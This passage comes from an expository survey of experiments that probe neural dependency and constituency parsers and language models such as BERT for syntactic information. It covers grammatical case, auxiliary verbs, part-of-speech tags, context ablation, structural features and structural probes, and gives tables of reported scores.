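| Hindi | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Portuguese | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 90.1 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Spanish | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Urdu | 87.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Arabic | 70.9 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
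| Hebrew | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

Characters helped most in Finnish and Turkish, which build long words from chains of endings. Nearly a quarter of the words in their development data never occurred in training, and characters raised the score on these words by 17.5 points in Finnish and 13.5 in Turkish. The oracle still beat the character LSTM in ten of the 12 languages, though its average lead across all 12 was only 0.6 points. Its lead was largest in German and Czech, where endings are often ambiguous.

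The errors fit this explanation. On the German development set, the oracle raised accuracy from 81.4% to 87.1% for nouns and from 86.0% to 93.2% for pronouns, but by only about one point for verbs. The noun *Gelände* ("terrain") can be nominative, accusative or dative, and in one sentence the character-based parser labelled it a subject when it was the object. Vania and colleagues also found 21 German errors in which the parser confused direct and indirect objects, and judged that knowing the case would probably have corrected 20 of them.

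They then probed the parsers for case in each word's input vector and in the sentence LSTM's output for that word. The baseline always predicts the word form's most frequent case in the training data.

| Language | Baseline | Character parser, input | Character parser, after sentence LSTM | Oracle, after sentence LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 71.1% | 74.4% | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| German | 35.2% | 35.7% | 80.8% | 99.7% |
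| Russian | 71.6% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| Finnish | 56.0% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 91.4% |

In Finnish, word endings show the case, so the probe could identify it from the input vector. In German, a word's spelling is almost no help, but context from the sentence LSTM raised accuracy by 45 points. Accuracy fell for other features, such as gender in Czech, which the probe identified 98.1% of the time from the input but only 71.2% of the time from the LSTM's output. The parser thus gained information about case from the surrounding words and lost information about gender, as one would expect if case is more useful for telling subjects from objects.

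The German figure could also be read another way. The parser learns to label subjects and objects, and subjects are usually nominative, so a probe could predict case from whatever the vectors encode about the label, even if the parser never determined the case first. The two readings differ for the hardest sentences, because if the parser mistakes an object for a subject, a probe that relies on the label would also get the case wrong.

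Vania and colleagues closed most of the gap by training a separate tagger to predict case and adding its output to the character input. The test score rose from 90.6 to 91.8 in Czech, from 84.5 to 86.4 in German and from 92.4 to 93.3 in Russian, close or equal to the oracle's scores. (On the German development set, the improvement was only 0.3 points.) The tagger had learned from sentences in the same treebanks, with the help of case labels and correct word categories. Evidently, the parser had missed some useful information about case when it learned from trees alone.

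They also trained a single network to predict case and parse at once. It predicted case on the test data more accurately than the separate tagger did in all three languages, for example 96.6% against 95.2% in Czech. But having better information about case in its vectors did little to improve its parsing, which gained 0.4 points in Czech and 0.2 in Russian and lost 0.1 in German.

### Verbs with and without auxiliaries

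Verbs pose a related problem because the information one word carries in one sentence may be split between two words in another. In "She eats it", the verb "eats" shows that the subject is singular and takes the object. In "She has eaten it", the auxiliary "has" agrees with the subject, while "eaten" takes the object. Universal Dependencies treats the main verb as the head and the auxiliary as its dependent, so a parser uses the vector for "eaten" when it links the whole verb group to other words.

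De Lhoneux, Stymne and Nivre (2019), in *What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?*, examined whether that vector contains what the vector for "eats" contains. They used parsers for Catalan, Croatian, Dutch and Finnish that receive words and characters but no tags. One probe predicted agreement, meaning the person and number that the verb marks, and another predicted transitivity, meaning whether the verb has an object in that sentence. The baseline always guesses the most common answer. The averages over the four languages were:

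| Vector | Transitivity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Single finite verb** (baseline) | 61.8% | 69.6% |
| Its word vector | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Its character vector | 72.5% | 96.5% |
| Its output from the sentence LSTM | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **Verb group with auxiliary** (baseline) | 59.4% | 71.8% |
| Main verb, output from the sentence LSTM | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Auxiliary, output from the sentence LSTM | 80.6% | 81.9% |
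| Main verb combined with auxiliary by a recursive layer | 82.5% | 84.6% |

A verb's spelling nearly always shows its agreement, and the sentence LSTM then loses part of that information. The word only partly predicts transitivity, since many verbs can occur with or without an object, and the sentence LSTM adds information from the context. Neither result comes from information that the LSTM spreads over the whole sentence. When de Lhoneux and colleagues probed a punctuation mark near the verb, accuracy was 5 points above its baseline for transitivity and no better than the baseline for agreement.

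Transitivity is a weaker test of learning than agreement, because the parser is trained to label objects and so already outputs something close to transitivity. It is not trained to predict agreement, so the 83.4% result for agreement suggests that this information helps with other decisions, such as finding the subject. Learning to parse also added information to the word vectors. Vectors of the same size that de Lhoneux and colleagues trained on the same sentences to predict words from their neighbours gave only 64.0% for transitivity and exactly the baseline for agreement.

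In a verb group, the main verb's vector contained transitivity but nothing about agreement. This is surprising because the parser must attach the subject to the main verb, and agreement could help it do so, though other clues such as word order may usually be enough. The auxiliary's vector contained both transitivity and agreement, but this result comes from parsers trained on trees in which the auxiliary is the head.

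The recursive layer is a small network that combines the vectors of the main verb and the auxiliary once the parser has linked them:

**c** = tanh(**W**[**v**_head, **v**_dependent, **r**] + **b**)

Here **v**_head and **v**_dependent are the vectors of the two words, **r** encodes the direction of the link, and **W** and **b** are learned. With this layer, a probe could decode agreement from the main verb's combined vector about as well as from a single finite verb, though the parser's attachment score did not improve. De Lhoneux and colleagues conclude that the layer lets a parser represent a verb group much like a single verb. But the layer takes the auxiliary's vector as input, and that vector already contained the agreement. As with the spelling features, the probe shows that the layer kept information it received, and a layer with random weights might keep much of it too.

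### Do part-of-speech tags still help?

Pretrained encoders such as BERT have met most words in many contexts before they learn to parse. One would expect them to need tags even less than a parser with a character LSTM does, and most results bear this out. *Improving Constituency Parsing with Span Attention* (2020) reports span parsers with and without predicted tags. Kim and Ko (2025), in *Dependency Parsing with the Structuralized Prompt Template*, removed the tags from the input of a dependency parser built on XLNet, another pretrained transformer. The scores below are F1 for the constituency parsers and labeled attachment score for the dependency parser, all on test data:

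| Parser | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency, BERT, English | 95.54 | 95.60 |
| Constituency, XLNet, English | 96.11 | 96.14 |
| Constituency, BERT, Chinese | 92.07 | 92.29 |
| Constituency, BERT, Arabic | 82.96 | 82.97 |
| Dependency, XLNet, English | 95.66 | 95.88 |

Tags can also serve as a second training task. Zhou and colleagues trained a tagger and a parser together and passed the tagger's vectors, not its chosen tags, to the parser. Without BERT, this raised the attachment score by 0.2 points in English and by 0.4 and 0.5 on two Chinese treebanks. With BERT, the gains were 0.1 to 0.3. Adding Chinese text with tags but no trees, which is much easier to produce than text with trees, raised the score slightly further. According to the summary of earlier work in *Parsing linearizations appreciate PoS tags* (2022), even an inaccurate tagger can help when a language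 has few parsed sentences and more tagged ones.

Correct tags are another matter. *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers* (2020) found that predicted tags help only if the tagger is extremely accurate, and that correct tags bring a disproportionate gain. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez traced the gain to particular words. Without tags, their parsers had an average attachment score of 77.52 over the 11 languages:

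| Tags supplied | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.52 |
| All predicted tags | 77.72 |
| Only the predicted tags that were right | 79.61 |
| Only correct tags for the words the tagger got wrong | 79.95 |
| All correct tags | 81.79 |

The taggers got about 5% of the words wrong, and correct tags for those words alone helped slightly more than correct tags for the other 95%. The parsers apparently already had most of the easy information. No real system could reproduce the last three rows, since selecting the tags requires the correct answers. Correct tags also reveal part of the tree. For example, whoever tagged "read" as an adjective in "no read messages" first had to understand how the phrase fits together.

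Correct tags still help a parser that uses BERT. When Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) gave them to a BERT-based dependency parser in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, its unlabeled attachment score rose from 93.5 to 93.8 in English, from 87.9 to 90.2 in German and from 87.4 to 90.1 in Chinese. Pretraining therefore left some ambiguities unresolved, particularly in German and Chinese.

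In their main experiments, Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned large language models to write dependency trees as tables. For English, GPT-4o mini scored 91.4 (LAS) when it wrote each word's tag, head and label together. It scored 93.1 when it tagged the whole sentence before writing the heads and labels, and 93.5 when it wrote the tags, heads and labels in three separate steps. No outside tagger supplied the tags, so the model gained from information it could already produce. Part of the improvement came from leaving out fewer words, as the first change raised the share of words that appeared in the output from 98.5% to 99.1%. The rest could come from having the tags available before choosing any heads, or merely from an extra pass through the sentence. Having the model copy the sentence without tags before parsing it would distinguish between these explanations.

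## Does a neural parser use the sentence structure its vectors carry?

A probe can read a property from a parser's vectors even if the parser never uses it. Suppose a span vector had two numbers, one for the phrase's label and one for its parent's. If the label scorer multiplied the second number by zero, that number would not affect its scores, but a probe could still use it to predict the parent's label perfectly. This may be why training a parser to predict grammatical case, or adding a recursive layer that made agreement decodable, hardly improved its parsing.

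Researchers can only find out what a parser uses by changing something and observing the effect. Most tests on parsers have either changed the words the encoder receives or added information about the tree to see whether it still helps.

### Sensitivity to distant words

A span vector comes from the LSTM's outputs at the two ends of the phrase, so it might depend only on the few words around those ends. Gaddy and colleagues tested this with derivatives, which measure how much an output changes in proportion to a very small change in an input. They picked one number at random from each LSTM output and computed its derivative with respect to each number in every word's input vector. For each word, they combined these derivatives into a norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. They then averaged the norms of words at the same distance from the output position.

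The closest words had the largest effect, but words 40 positions away still had a substantial one. Distant words therefore influence the LSTM's outputs, but they may not influence the tree, because the label scorer may make little use of the number the researchers happened to pick. The norm also doesn't show whether a distant word contributes its identity, its category or its role in the sentence.

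Derivatives can also miss an effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the derivative is zero, even though lowering the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The gates of an LSTM flatten out similarly, so a word with a decisive effect could still have a small derivative.

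### Truncating and shuffling the context

In their second test, Gaddy and colleagues removed the distant words by training new parsers whose LSTM ran only over the *k* words on either side of each end of a span, with *k* ranging from 2 to 30. An LSTM that reads the whole sentence can also keep track of how many words it has read, which indicates a span's position and length. To preserve this information, they gave the truncated LSTM a learned starting memory for each position in the sentence.

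With *k* = 3, F1 on the development section was 89.92, compared with 92.22 for the full parser. Most of the accuracy therefore came from nearby words, but F1 kept improving as the window grew, and words more than ten positions away still affected it.

Distant words could help in two ways. The parser might benefit just from knowing which words occur, or it might need their order, without which most of the sentence's structure is lost. To separate these, Gaddy and colleagues kept all the words but shuffled those outside the window. They shuffled the words on the left and on the right separately, so the LSTM still received each word on the correct side. Take the position after "bought" in this sentence, with *k* = 2:

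| | Left of the position | Right of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The man who sold the old car bought | a bike |
| Shuffled | old who the sold The man car bought | a bike |

The shuffled version still contains "who" and "sold", which suggest a relative clause somewhere on the left. But it no longer shows that "car" is the object of "sold" or that "man" is the subject of "bought".

The parsers with shuffled words did much better than the truncated ones, so knowing which distant words occur is useful even without their order. They still did worse than the full parser, even when the unshuffled window was fairly large, so the order of distant words also helps. This is the best evidence from these context tests that the LSTM uses something like structure, but it doesn't show that the LSTM represents a tree. The parser might use a simple pattern, such as a comma before "who", without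 representing the whole clause.

Language models seem to depend less than parsers on the order of distant words. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled the earlier text given to an LSTM that predicts the next word. Shuffling words within a 20-word stretch made the predictions much worse when the stretch was the most recent 20 words, but had far less effect further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back left the predictions as good as before, although replacing those words with others made the predictions worse. Sentences in their newspaper text averaged about 21 words, so order mattered mainly within the current sentence and the few before it. A parser receives only one sentence, which may be why even its distant words need to be in order.

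### What retraining can show

Gaddy and colleagues trained a new parser for each window size, so the truncated parsers are different networks from the one whose vectors they probed. Khandelwal and colleagues instead altered the input to a trained network, because they wanted to know what information a normally trained model uses. They point out that the resulting losses are upper bounds, since a network trained on altered input would probably perform better.

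The choice can change the result completely. Kitaev and Klein tried both methods on their transformer-based parser, in which words draw information from each other by a process called attention. They prevented words from attending to others beyond a certain distance, either only when testing the finished parser or also during training:

| Maximum distance | F1, limited only in testing | F1, retrained with the limit |
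|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.65 | 92.74 |
| 10 | 89.83 | 92.92 |
| 20 | 92.48 | 93.06 |
| No limit | 93.15 | 93.15 |

A limit of five words lowered the parser's score by 11.5 points when imposed after training, but by 0.4 when the parser was trained with it. Part of the reason is that the limit applies to each of the encoder's eight layers separately, so information can move a few words further in each one. A parser trained with a limit of ten can still draw on words about 80 positions away.

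The finished parser had not learned to pass information along in this way. Some parts of its attention nearly always pointed to the marker at the start of the sentence, perhaps to collect information about the whole sentence there. When Kitaev and Klein exempted the markers and the first and last words from the five-word limit, the parser's F1 recovered from 81.65 to 89.82. So most of the original loss came from disrupting this mechanism rather than from making distant words unavailable to each other.

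Image classifiers show the same problem in an extreme form. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently contained most of the necessary information, and the first classifier failed because it had not been trained on such images.

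In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) treat training on altered text as a measure of how much usable information the change removes, and altering text only in testing as a measure of how sensitive a trained model is to the change. They deleted everything except the nouns from the earlier part of a text. When they trained as well as tested a transformer on such text, the deletion removed only 20% of the usable information that this part provided for the next 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same kind of deletion seriously harmed the performance of a model trained on ordinary text.

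Retraining still allows an inference about the original parser. If the original parser's scores did not depend on words outside the window, a truncated parser could in principle compute the same scores and reach the same F1. The truncated parser's F1 was lower, so the original must depend on those words, unless training failed to find good enough weights or the learned starting memory was a poor substitute for the missing information about position. The same argument applies to word order.

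Even if a retrained parser does just as well without some words, the original could still have used them, because the new parser may have learned to rely on other clues. Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### The same words in a simpler network

To test whether the LSTM helps only because it can take in so many words, Gaddy and colleagues replaced it with a feedforward network, which joins the vectors of the words in the window end to end and passes the result through hidden layers. With *k* = 3, it received the same words as the truncated LSTM, along with a learned vector for the position. They tried one, two and three hidden layers, with sizes one, two or four times that of the LSTM's output. The best of these networks had an F1 of 83.39, compared with 89.92 for the LSTM.

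This 6.5-point gap is nearly three times the loss from truncating the LSTM to three words. The amount of context was the same, so it can't explain the gap. The words were also informative enough, since Hall and colleagues' small grammar had done much better with hand-chosen features of a few nearby words.

Gaddy and colleagues conclude that some property of the LSTM suits it to summarizing context, but they don't identify that property. The property may be that an LSTM applies the same weights to every word, while a feedforward network has separate weights for each position in the window and must learn what "the" indicates in each one. It isn't unique to LSTMs, since Kitaev and Klein raised F1 on the development section from 92.24 to 92.67 by replacing the LSTM with a transformer. The comparison therefore tests which networks learn well from a treebank, not whether the parser uses information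 about the tree.

### Adding the tree back as features

Dependency parsers allow a more direct test, because older ones used explicit features for the words around a link in the tree. If an encoder supplies the same information, adding those features to a parser should help only parsers without the encoder.

Kiperwasser and Goldberg (2016), in *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations*, introduced the design that these experiments use. They built two kinds of parser, in which a small network uses the LSTM's vectors for a few words to score either possible steps or possible links.

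A transition-based parser works through a sentence from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack. At each step, it either moves the next word onto the stack or links two words and removes the dependent. For "She plays tennis", it could move "She" and "plays" onto the stack, link "She" to "plays" and remove "She", then move "tennis" onto the stack and link it to "plays". When the parser reaches "tennis", the tree already links "She" to "plays". A structural feature could supply the vector for "She", which would show that the verb already has a subject and that "tennis" is probably its object.

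A graph-based parser instead scores every possible link between a head and a dependent, then searches for the tree with the highest total score. Here a structural feature might be a sibling, meaning another dependent of the same head.

Kiperwasser and Goldberg tested their transition-based parser with four word vectors and with an extended set of 11, which included dependents already attached. The labeled attachment score for English was 91.0 with four vectors and 91.2 with 11. They suggested that the LSTM estimates much of the tree information missing from the smaller set, but did not test this.

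Falenska and Kuhn (2019), in *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, did test it, on the Penn Treebank and nine treebanks from Universal Dependencies. Their basic transition-based parser used the vectors of the top two words on the stack and the next word in the sentence. The extended version again had 11 vectors. The basic graph-based parser used the vectors of the head and the dependent, and the extended version also used a sibling's. They trained each parser six times. The average attachment scores (LAS) on the ten test sets were:

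| Parser with an LSTM encoder | Basic | With structural features |
|---|---|---|
| Transition-based | 76.43 | 75.56 |
| Graph-based | 77.74 | 77.89 |

The sibling feature made a statistically significant difference on only two of the ten treebanks. In the transition-based parser, the extra features significantly lowered the score on seven.

Without the LSTM, the small network received word vectors that did not depend on context, and structural features helped a good deal. In the transition-based parser, adding the leftmost dependent of the top word on the stack raised the average score by 5.15 points, and adding the rightmost dependent of the word below it raised the score by another 1.12. In the graph-based parser, adding sibling features gained 0.81 points, even when the parser already had the distance between head and dependent and the two words on either side of each. With the LSTM, the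 gain from siblings was only 0.07 points.

The sibling feature improved the graph-based parser's accuracy more than 11 times as much without the LSTM as with it. The parser makes fewer errors with the LSTM, which leaves fewer for the feature to correct, but that can't explain such a large difference. It still got about 22% of words wrong with the LSTM, so even a parser that got every word wrong would make less than five times as many errors. The LSTM must therefore supply most of what the sibling feature supplied.

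The transition-based result is harder to interpret. This parser never revises a step, and Falenska and Kuhn suggest that its structural features make early mistakes worse. Once the parser has attached a wrong dependent, that word's vector becomes an input to later decisions, in combinations that did not occur in training. Consistent with this, the extended parser fell further behind on long links, which are more exposed to earlier mistakes. The features could therefore contain some useful information despite the lower score. The graph-based parser avoids this problem because it compares whole trees and finds the best one exactly. Its result is better evidence that the features are redundant.

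### Words that are close in the tree

To see where the encoder gets this information, Falenska and Kuhn adapted Gaddy and colleagues' derivatives. They defined the impact of word *i* on the encoder's output vector **v** for some word as

impact(**v**, *i*) = 100 × ‖∂**v**/∂**x**ᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖∂**v**/∂**x**ⱼ‖

where **x**ᵢ is the input vector of word *i*, the double bars are the norm and the sum covers every word in the sentence. If three words had norms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their impacts would be 60%, 30% and 10%. Falenska and Kuhn then grouped the words by their distance from the word in question and by their relation to it in the treebank's tree.

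Words close in the tree had more impact than other words at the same distance in the sentence. In the transition-based parser, the average impact of a word five positions away was below 2.5%. Dependents and siblings at that distance had slightly more impact, while heads and grandparents (the heads of heads) had around 5%. The graph-based parser showed a similar pattern, and heads ten or more positions away had an especially strong effect.

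Comparing words at the same distance rules out the simplest explanation, that related words matter only because they tend to be near. But the result could also be explained by word class. Heads and grandparents are mostly verbs and nouns, and hardly ever articles or punctuation marks. If verbs had more impact than articles regardless of their place in the tree, heads would still have more impact than the average word. Comparing heads with other verbs and nouns at the same distance would settle this.

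Falenska and Kuhn next computed how much each word affected the score of the step or link that the parser chose, so numbers that the scorer doesn't use don't count. The words whose vectors went directly into the scorer had the most impact. In the transition-based parser, the next two were the leftmost dependent of the top word and the rightmost dependent of the word below it, the same two features that had helped most when the parser had no LSTM. In the graph-based parser, siblings and the dependent's own dependents were among the next three. Both parsers' decisions are therefore sensitive to words that people once selected by hand, although the scorer no longer receives their vectors.

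As a final test, they retrained the parsers, recomputing the encoder's vectors for each decision as if one such related word were not in the sentence. Apart from the words the scorer uses directly, the largest losses in the transition-based parser came from removing the same two dependents. In the graph-based parser, removing siblings did the most harm, followed by dependents of the dependent and grandparents.

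Removing a word takes away its relation to the other words, but it also moves the remaining words closer together and can make the sentence ungrammatical. When Falenska and Kuhn removed one of the transition-based parser's main words from the encoder but still gave its original vector to the scorer, accuracy fell visibly. They suggest that the parser had lost information about the distance between the main words. Removing the rightmost dependent of the third word on the stack did almost no harm, so recomputing the vectors is not damaging in itself. For the graph-based parser, they used the correct trees to decide which words to remove, so a word's absence could itself have given the parser information about the tree.

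The losses are also a poor guide to which words the original parser relied on most. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that a retrained model is only a surrogate, and that conclusions from it might not hold for the original. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained a classifier. Its accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice depended on which pixels the original classifier used, but the rectangle removed parts of the bird that the remaining pixels could not replace. Likewise, removing siblings may lower a parser's accuracy more than removing grandparents because other words make up for a missing grandparent more easily.

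These tests show that the parsers depend on words that are close in the tree, but not that the encoder represents the syntactic relations themselves. In "She plays tennis", the score for linking "tennis" to "plays" might depend on "She" because the encoder treats it as the verb's subject, or just because a pronoun before a verb makes an object after it more likely. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to change what the vectors encode about the relation without changing the words.

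### Composing vectors along the tree

A parser can also build structure into its vectors as it works. Recursive composition applies a layer like the one for verbs and auxiliaries to every link, so that a head's vector comes to represent everything attached to it so far. De Lhoneux, Ballesteros and Nivre (2019), in *Recursive Subtree Composition in LSTM-Based Dependency Parsing*, report that this had raised an earlier parser's attachment score by 1.3 points in English and 2.1 in Chinese. That parser had no encoder to give each word a vector reflecting the whole sentence.

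They added composition to a transition-based parser that did have such an encoder, for nine languages. They also trained versions in which the LSTM ran in only one direction. With the better of two composition networks, the average attachment scores (LAS) on development data were:

| LSTM encoder | Without composition | With composition |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Right to left only | 79.8 | 81.2 |
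| Left to right only | 75.1 | 75.7 |

Composition made almost no difference with the full encoder, but it recovered 1.4 of the 1.6 points lost when the encoder had only the right-to-left LSTM. This LSTM's output for a word reflects the words after it, so the parser has little information about how the earlier words fit together. Composition and the left-to-right LSTM are evidently close substitutes, since both supply that information, the LSTM by reading the earlier words in order and composition by following the links already made.

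Composition recovered only 0.6 of the 6.3 points lost without the right-to-left LSTM, because it cannot cover words that the parser has not reached. The loss was greatest in languages where heads tend to follow their dependents. The score fell from 94.6 to 83.3 in Japanese and from 72.9 to 57.4 in Chinese. Much of what the encoder contributes to this kind of parser is therefore information about upcoming words, which features of the partly built tree cannot provide.

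Composition is redundant for accuracy, but the LSTM's vectors may not contain the same subtrees. De Lhoneux and colleagues point out that a wrong attachment also produces a misleading composed vector, so the benefits and the harm might cancel out. Falenska and Kuhn's extended transition-based parser has the same problem. One could remove it by giving each parser the correct sequence of earlier steps and measuring only how often it chooses the right next step. If composition or structural features still brought no improvement, the encoder would already be supplying whatever the parser could use from them. If they did help, the LSTM's vectors would be missing useful information about the tree, which ordinary scores don't reveal.

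## Do networks trained without parse trees learn the same information?

A parser trains on trees, so its vectors should contain information about them. Language models and translation systems train on plain text. If a probe can predict the same labels from their vectors, a network can learn much of what a treebank records without training on trees, presumably because the information helps it predict or translate words.

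### The labels above a word

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained classifiers to predict syntactic features of English sentences from the vectors of translation networks. In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) applied a similar method to four kinds of LSTM network, trained to parse dependencies, find semantic roles (who did what to whom), translate English into German, or predict the next word.

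A classifier with one hidden layer received the frozen vector of a word and predicted the word's tag and the labels of the three constituents above it. For "meal" in "The flight includes a meal", the correct answers would be N, NP, VP and S. The baseline always picks the word's most frequent label. The accuracies below come from each network's best layer, whose number is in brackets (layer 0 is the input):

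| Source of the prediction | Tag | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0% | 81.9% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Dependency parser | 99.9% (0) | 93.8% (3) | 82.5% (4) | 71.8% (4) |
| Semantic roles | 90.6% (1) | 88.9% (2) | 75.5% (3) | 64.5% (3) |
| Translation | 92.7% (1) | 90.9% (3) | 77.8% (4) | 67.5% (4) |
| Language model | 93.6% (2) | 92.3% (2) | 78.6% (2) | 64.2% (2) |

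Every network beat the baseline at every level. For grandparent labels, the parser gained 28 points over the baseline and the language model 24, so predicting words had taught the network most of what parsing had. Blevins and colleagues point out that the comparison is rough because the networks differed in design and training text. The parser also received the correct tags as input, which explains its 99.9% score and probably helped with the other labels. But it was trained on dependency trees, which contain no constituent labels, so none of the four networks had trained on the constituent labels used in the test.

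In three of the networks, labels higher in the tree were easiest to read from deeper layers. Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer builds on the syntax in the layer below. The language model does not fit this account well, since all four of its scores peaked in the second layer. Its accuracy on great-grandparent labels fell to 59.7% in the last layer, perhaps because information about the next word had displaced some of the syntactic information.

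They also trained a classifier to tell whether two words were head and dependent. Using each network's best layer, its accuracy was 95% for the parser, 80% for the language model, 79% for the role network and 73% for the translation network, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the incorrect heads were random words from the same sentence. A word's head is usually close by, so a classifier could do well by detecting which words are near each other.

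Zhang and Bowman had found that an untrained LSTM could beat a word baseline by a wide margin, but Blevins and colleagues did not test one. Chang and Rafferty provide a useful control. They trained the same translation network on the same English sentences with six target languages, including English itself. The English-to-English version only had to copy its input. It did so almost perfectly, but it was the only version that did not consistently beat the baseline for the labels above a word. The other five all did, and their accuracies differed by less than two points. Running a trained LSTM over English text is therefore not enough to make these labels decodable, because the training task also has to reward learning how words relate to each other.

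### Trees as distances

Labels cover only the path from a word up to the top of the tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole tree at once. Their structural probe uses the distance between each pair of words in a dependency tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article explaining the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The distance from "chef" to "was" is 1, because "chef" is the subject of "was". The distance from "store" to "was" is 4, by way of "to", "ran" and "chef", although the two words are next to each other in the sentence. Given all the distances, one can redraw the tree by linking the words that are 1 apart.

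The probe tests whether the network's vectors have the same distances once a matrix **B** has removed everything irrelevant:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖**B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖²

Here **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the vectors of the two words, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squares of the components. Training on treebank sentences adjusts **B**, which is the same for every pair of words in every sentence, to bring *d* as close as possible to the true distances.

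In "She plays tennis", the verb is at distance 1 from each of the other words, which are at distance 2 from each other. Suppose a network had these vectors, and **B** simply kept the first two numbers:

| Word | Network's vector | After applying **B** |
|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| plays | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| tennis | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) |

The squared distances between the original vectors are 17 for "She" and "plays", 5 for "plays" and "tennis", and 6 for "She" and "tennis". The method builds a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance, so with these vectors it would wrongly link "She" to "tennis". Applying **B** changes the squared distances to 1, 1 and 2, the same as in the tree. Squaring the distances lets each link have its own direction in space, because squared lengths at right angles add up, just as links along a path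 do.

Distances do not show which of two linked words is the head. A second matrix, trained in the same way, makes the squared length of a word's vector match its depth in the tree. The head is the word nearer the top. In the example, the first matrix happens to do this too, since "plays" has length 0 and the other two words have length 1.

Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for simpler vectors, such as word vectors that ignore context. They took this as evidence that the geometry of these models contains entire syntax trees. The trees are only approximate. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows some in which "the" depends on a verb, a mistake that parsers don't normally make.

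### Help from meaning and proximity

The probe could also be using clues that have little to do with syntax. In ordinary text, the meanings of "ate" and "soup" help show that the words belong together. To remove such clues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in the test sentences with invented ones that look English and have the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The correct trees stayed the same, and the probes were still the ones trained on normal text.

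They tried the structural probe and a similar probe trained only to get the final tree right. With the second probe, the share of links found fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word and its position.

The structural probe's score is the correlation between the distances it predicts and the true ones. One baseline ignores the words and always returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on the altered ones, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking every word to the next. BERT's lead was small even on normal sentences, so a high correlation by itself is poor evidence that a model has learned syntax.

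Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning. They make no claim about the language models, since a probe trained on nonsense sentences might do better. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. When an invented verb replaces "put" in "She put the book on the table", it is no longer clear where "on the table" belongs, but only the original tree counts as correct, so even a perfect parser would lose points.

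A more serious problem is that probes depend on how close together words are. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT and two language models with 7 billion parameters, then tested them on 80,000 sentences built from templates. Putting three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered the probe's accuracy on that link by about 40 points. In real text, for links about ten levels down in the tree, the probe did no better than the model's vectors without the probe's learned matrix.

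The trees that a structural probe recovers fall short of what a grammar supplied most clearly when a single prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and most of its trees for such sentences were wrong. A grammar avoids this error because the rule S → NP VP applies however long the subject is.

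The probe may be partly at fault. Most links in its training data join adjacent words, and a matrix cannot recover a structure that the model encodes in a more complicated way. Reading direction could matter too. The two larger models read from left to right, so the vector for "keys" is final before the model reaches "are". BERT reads in both directions and did somewhat better on these sentences.

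How predictable a word was from its context made almost no difference. This is consistent with the experiment with invented words, because an unexpected but familiar word still has a meaning and a known category. Despite these weaknesses, the probe found links far more accurately than a baseline that used only the distance between words.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, separated grammar from meaning in a different way. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. They then applied the probe to sentences that people had judged grammatical or ungrammatical, and it distinguished them better than the language model's probabilities did. The probe did worse than the probabilities when both sentences were grammatical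 but one was implausible, so it was evidently detecting something other than plausibility.

The English probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when sentences were scored by probability instead. In Chinese the figures were 67% and 58%. But a model can detect that a sentence is ungrammatical without representing its tree, because a few words in an impossible order are often enough to show it.

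### Distinctions that dependency trees omit

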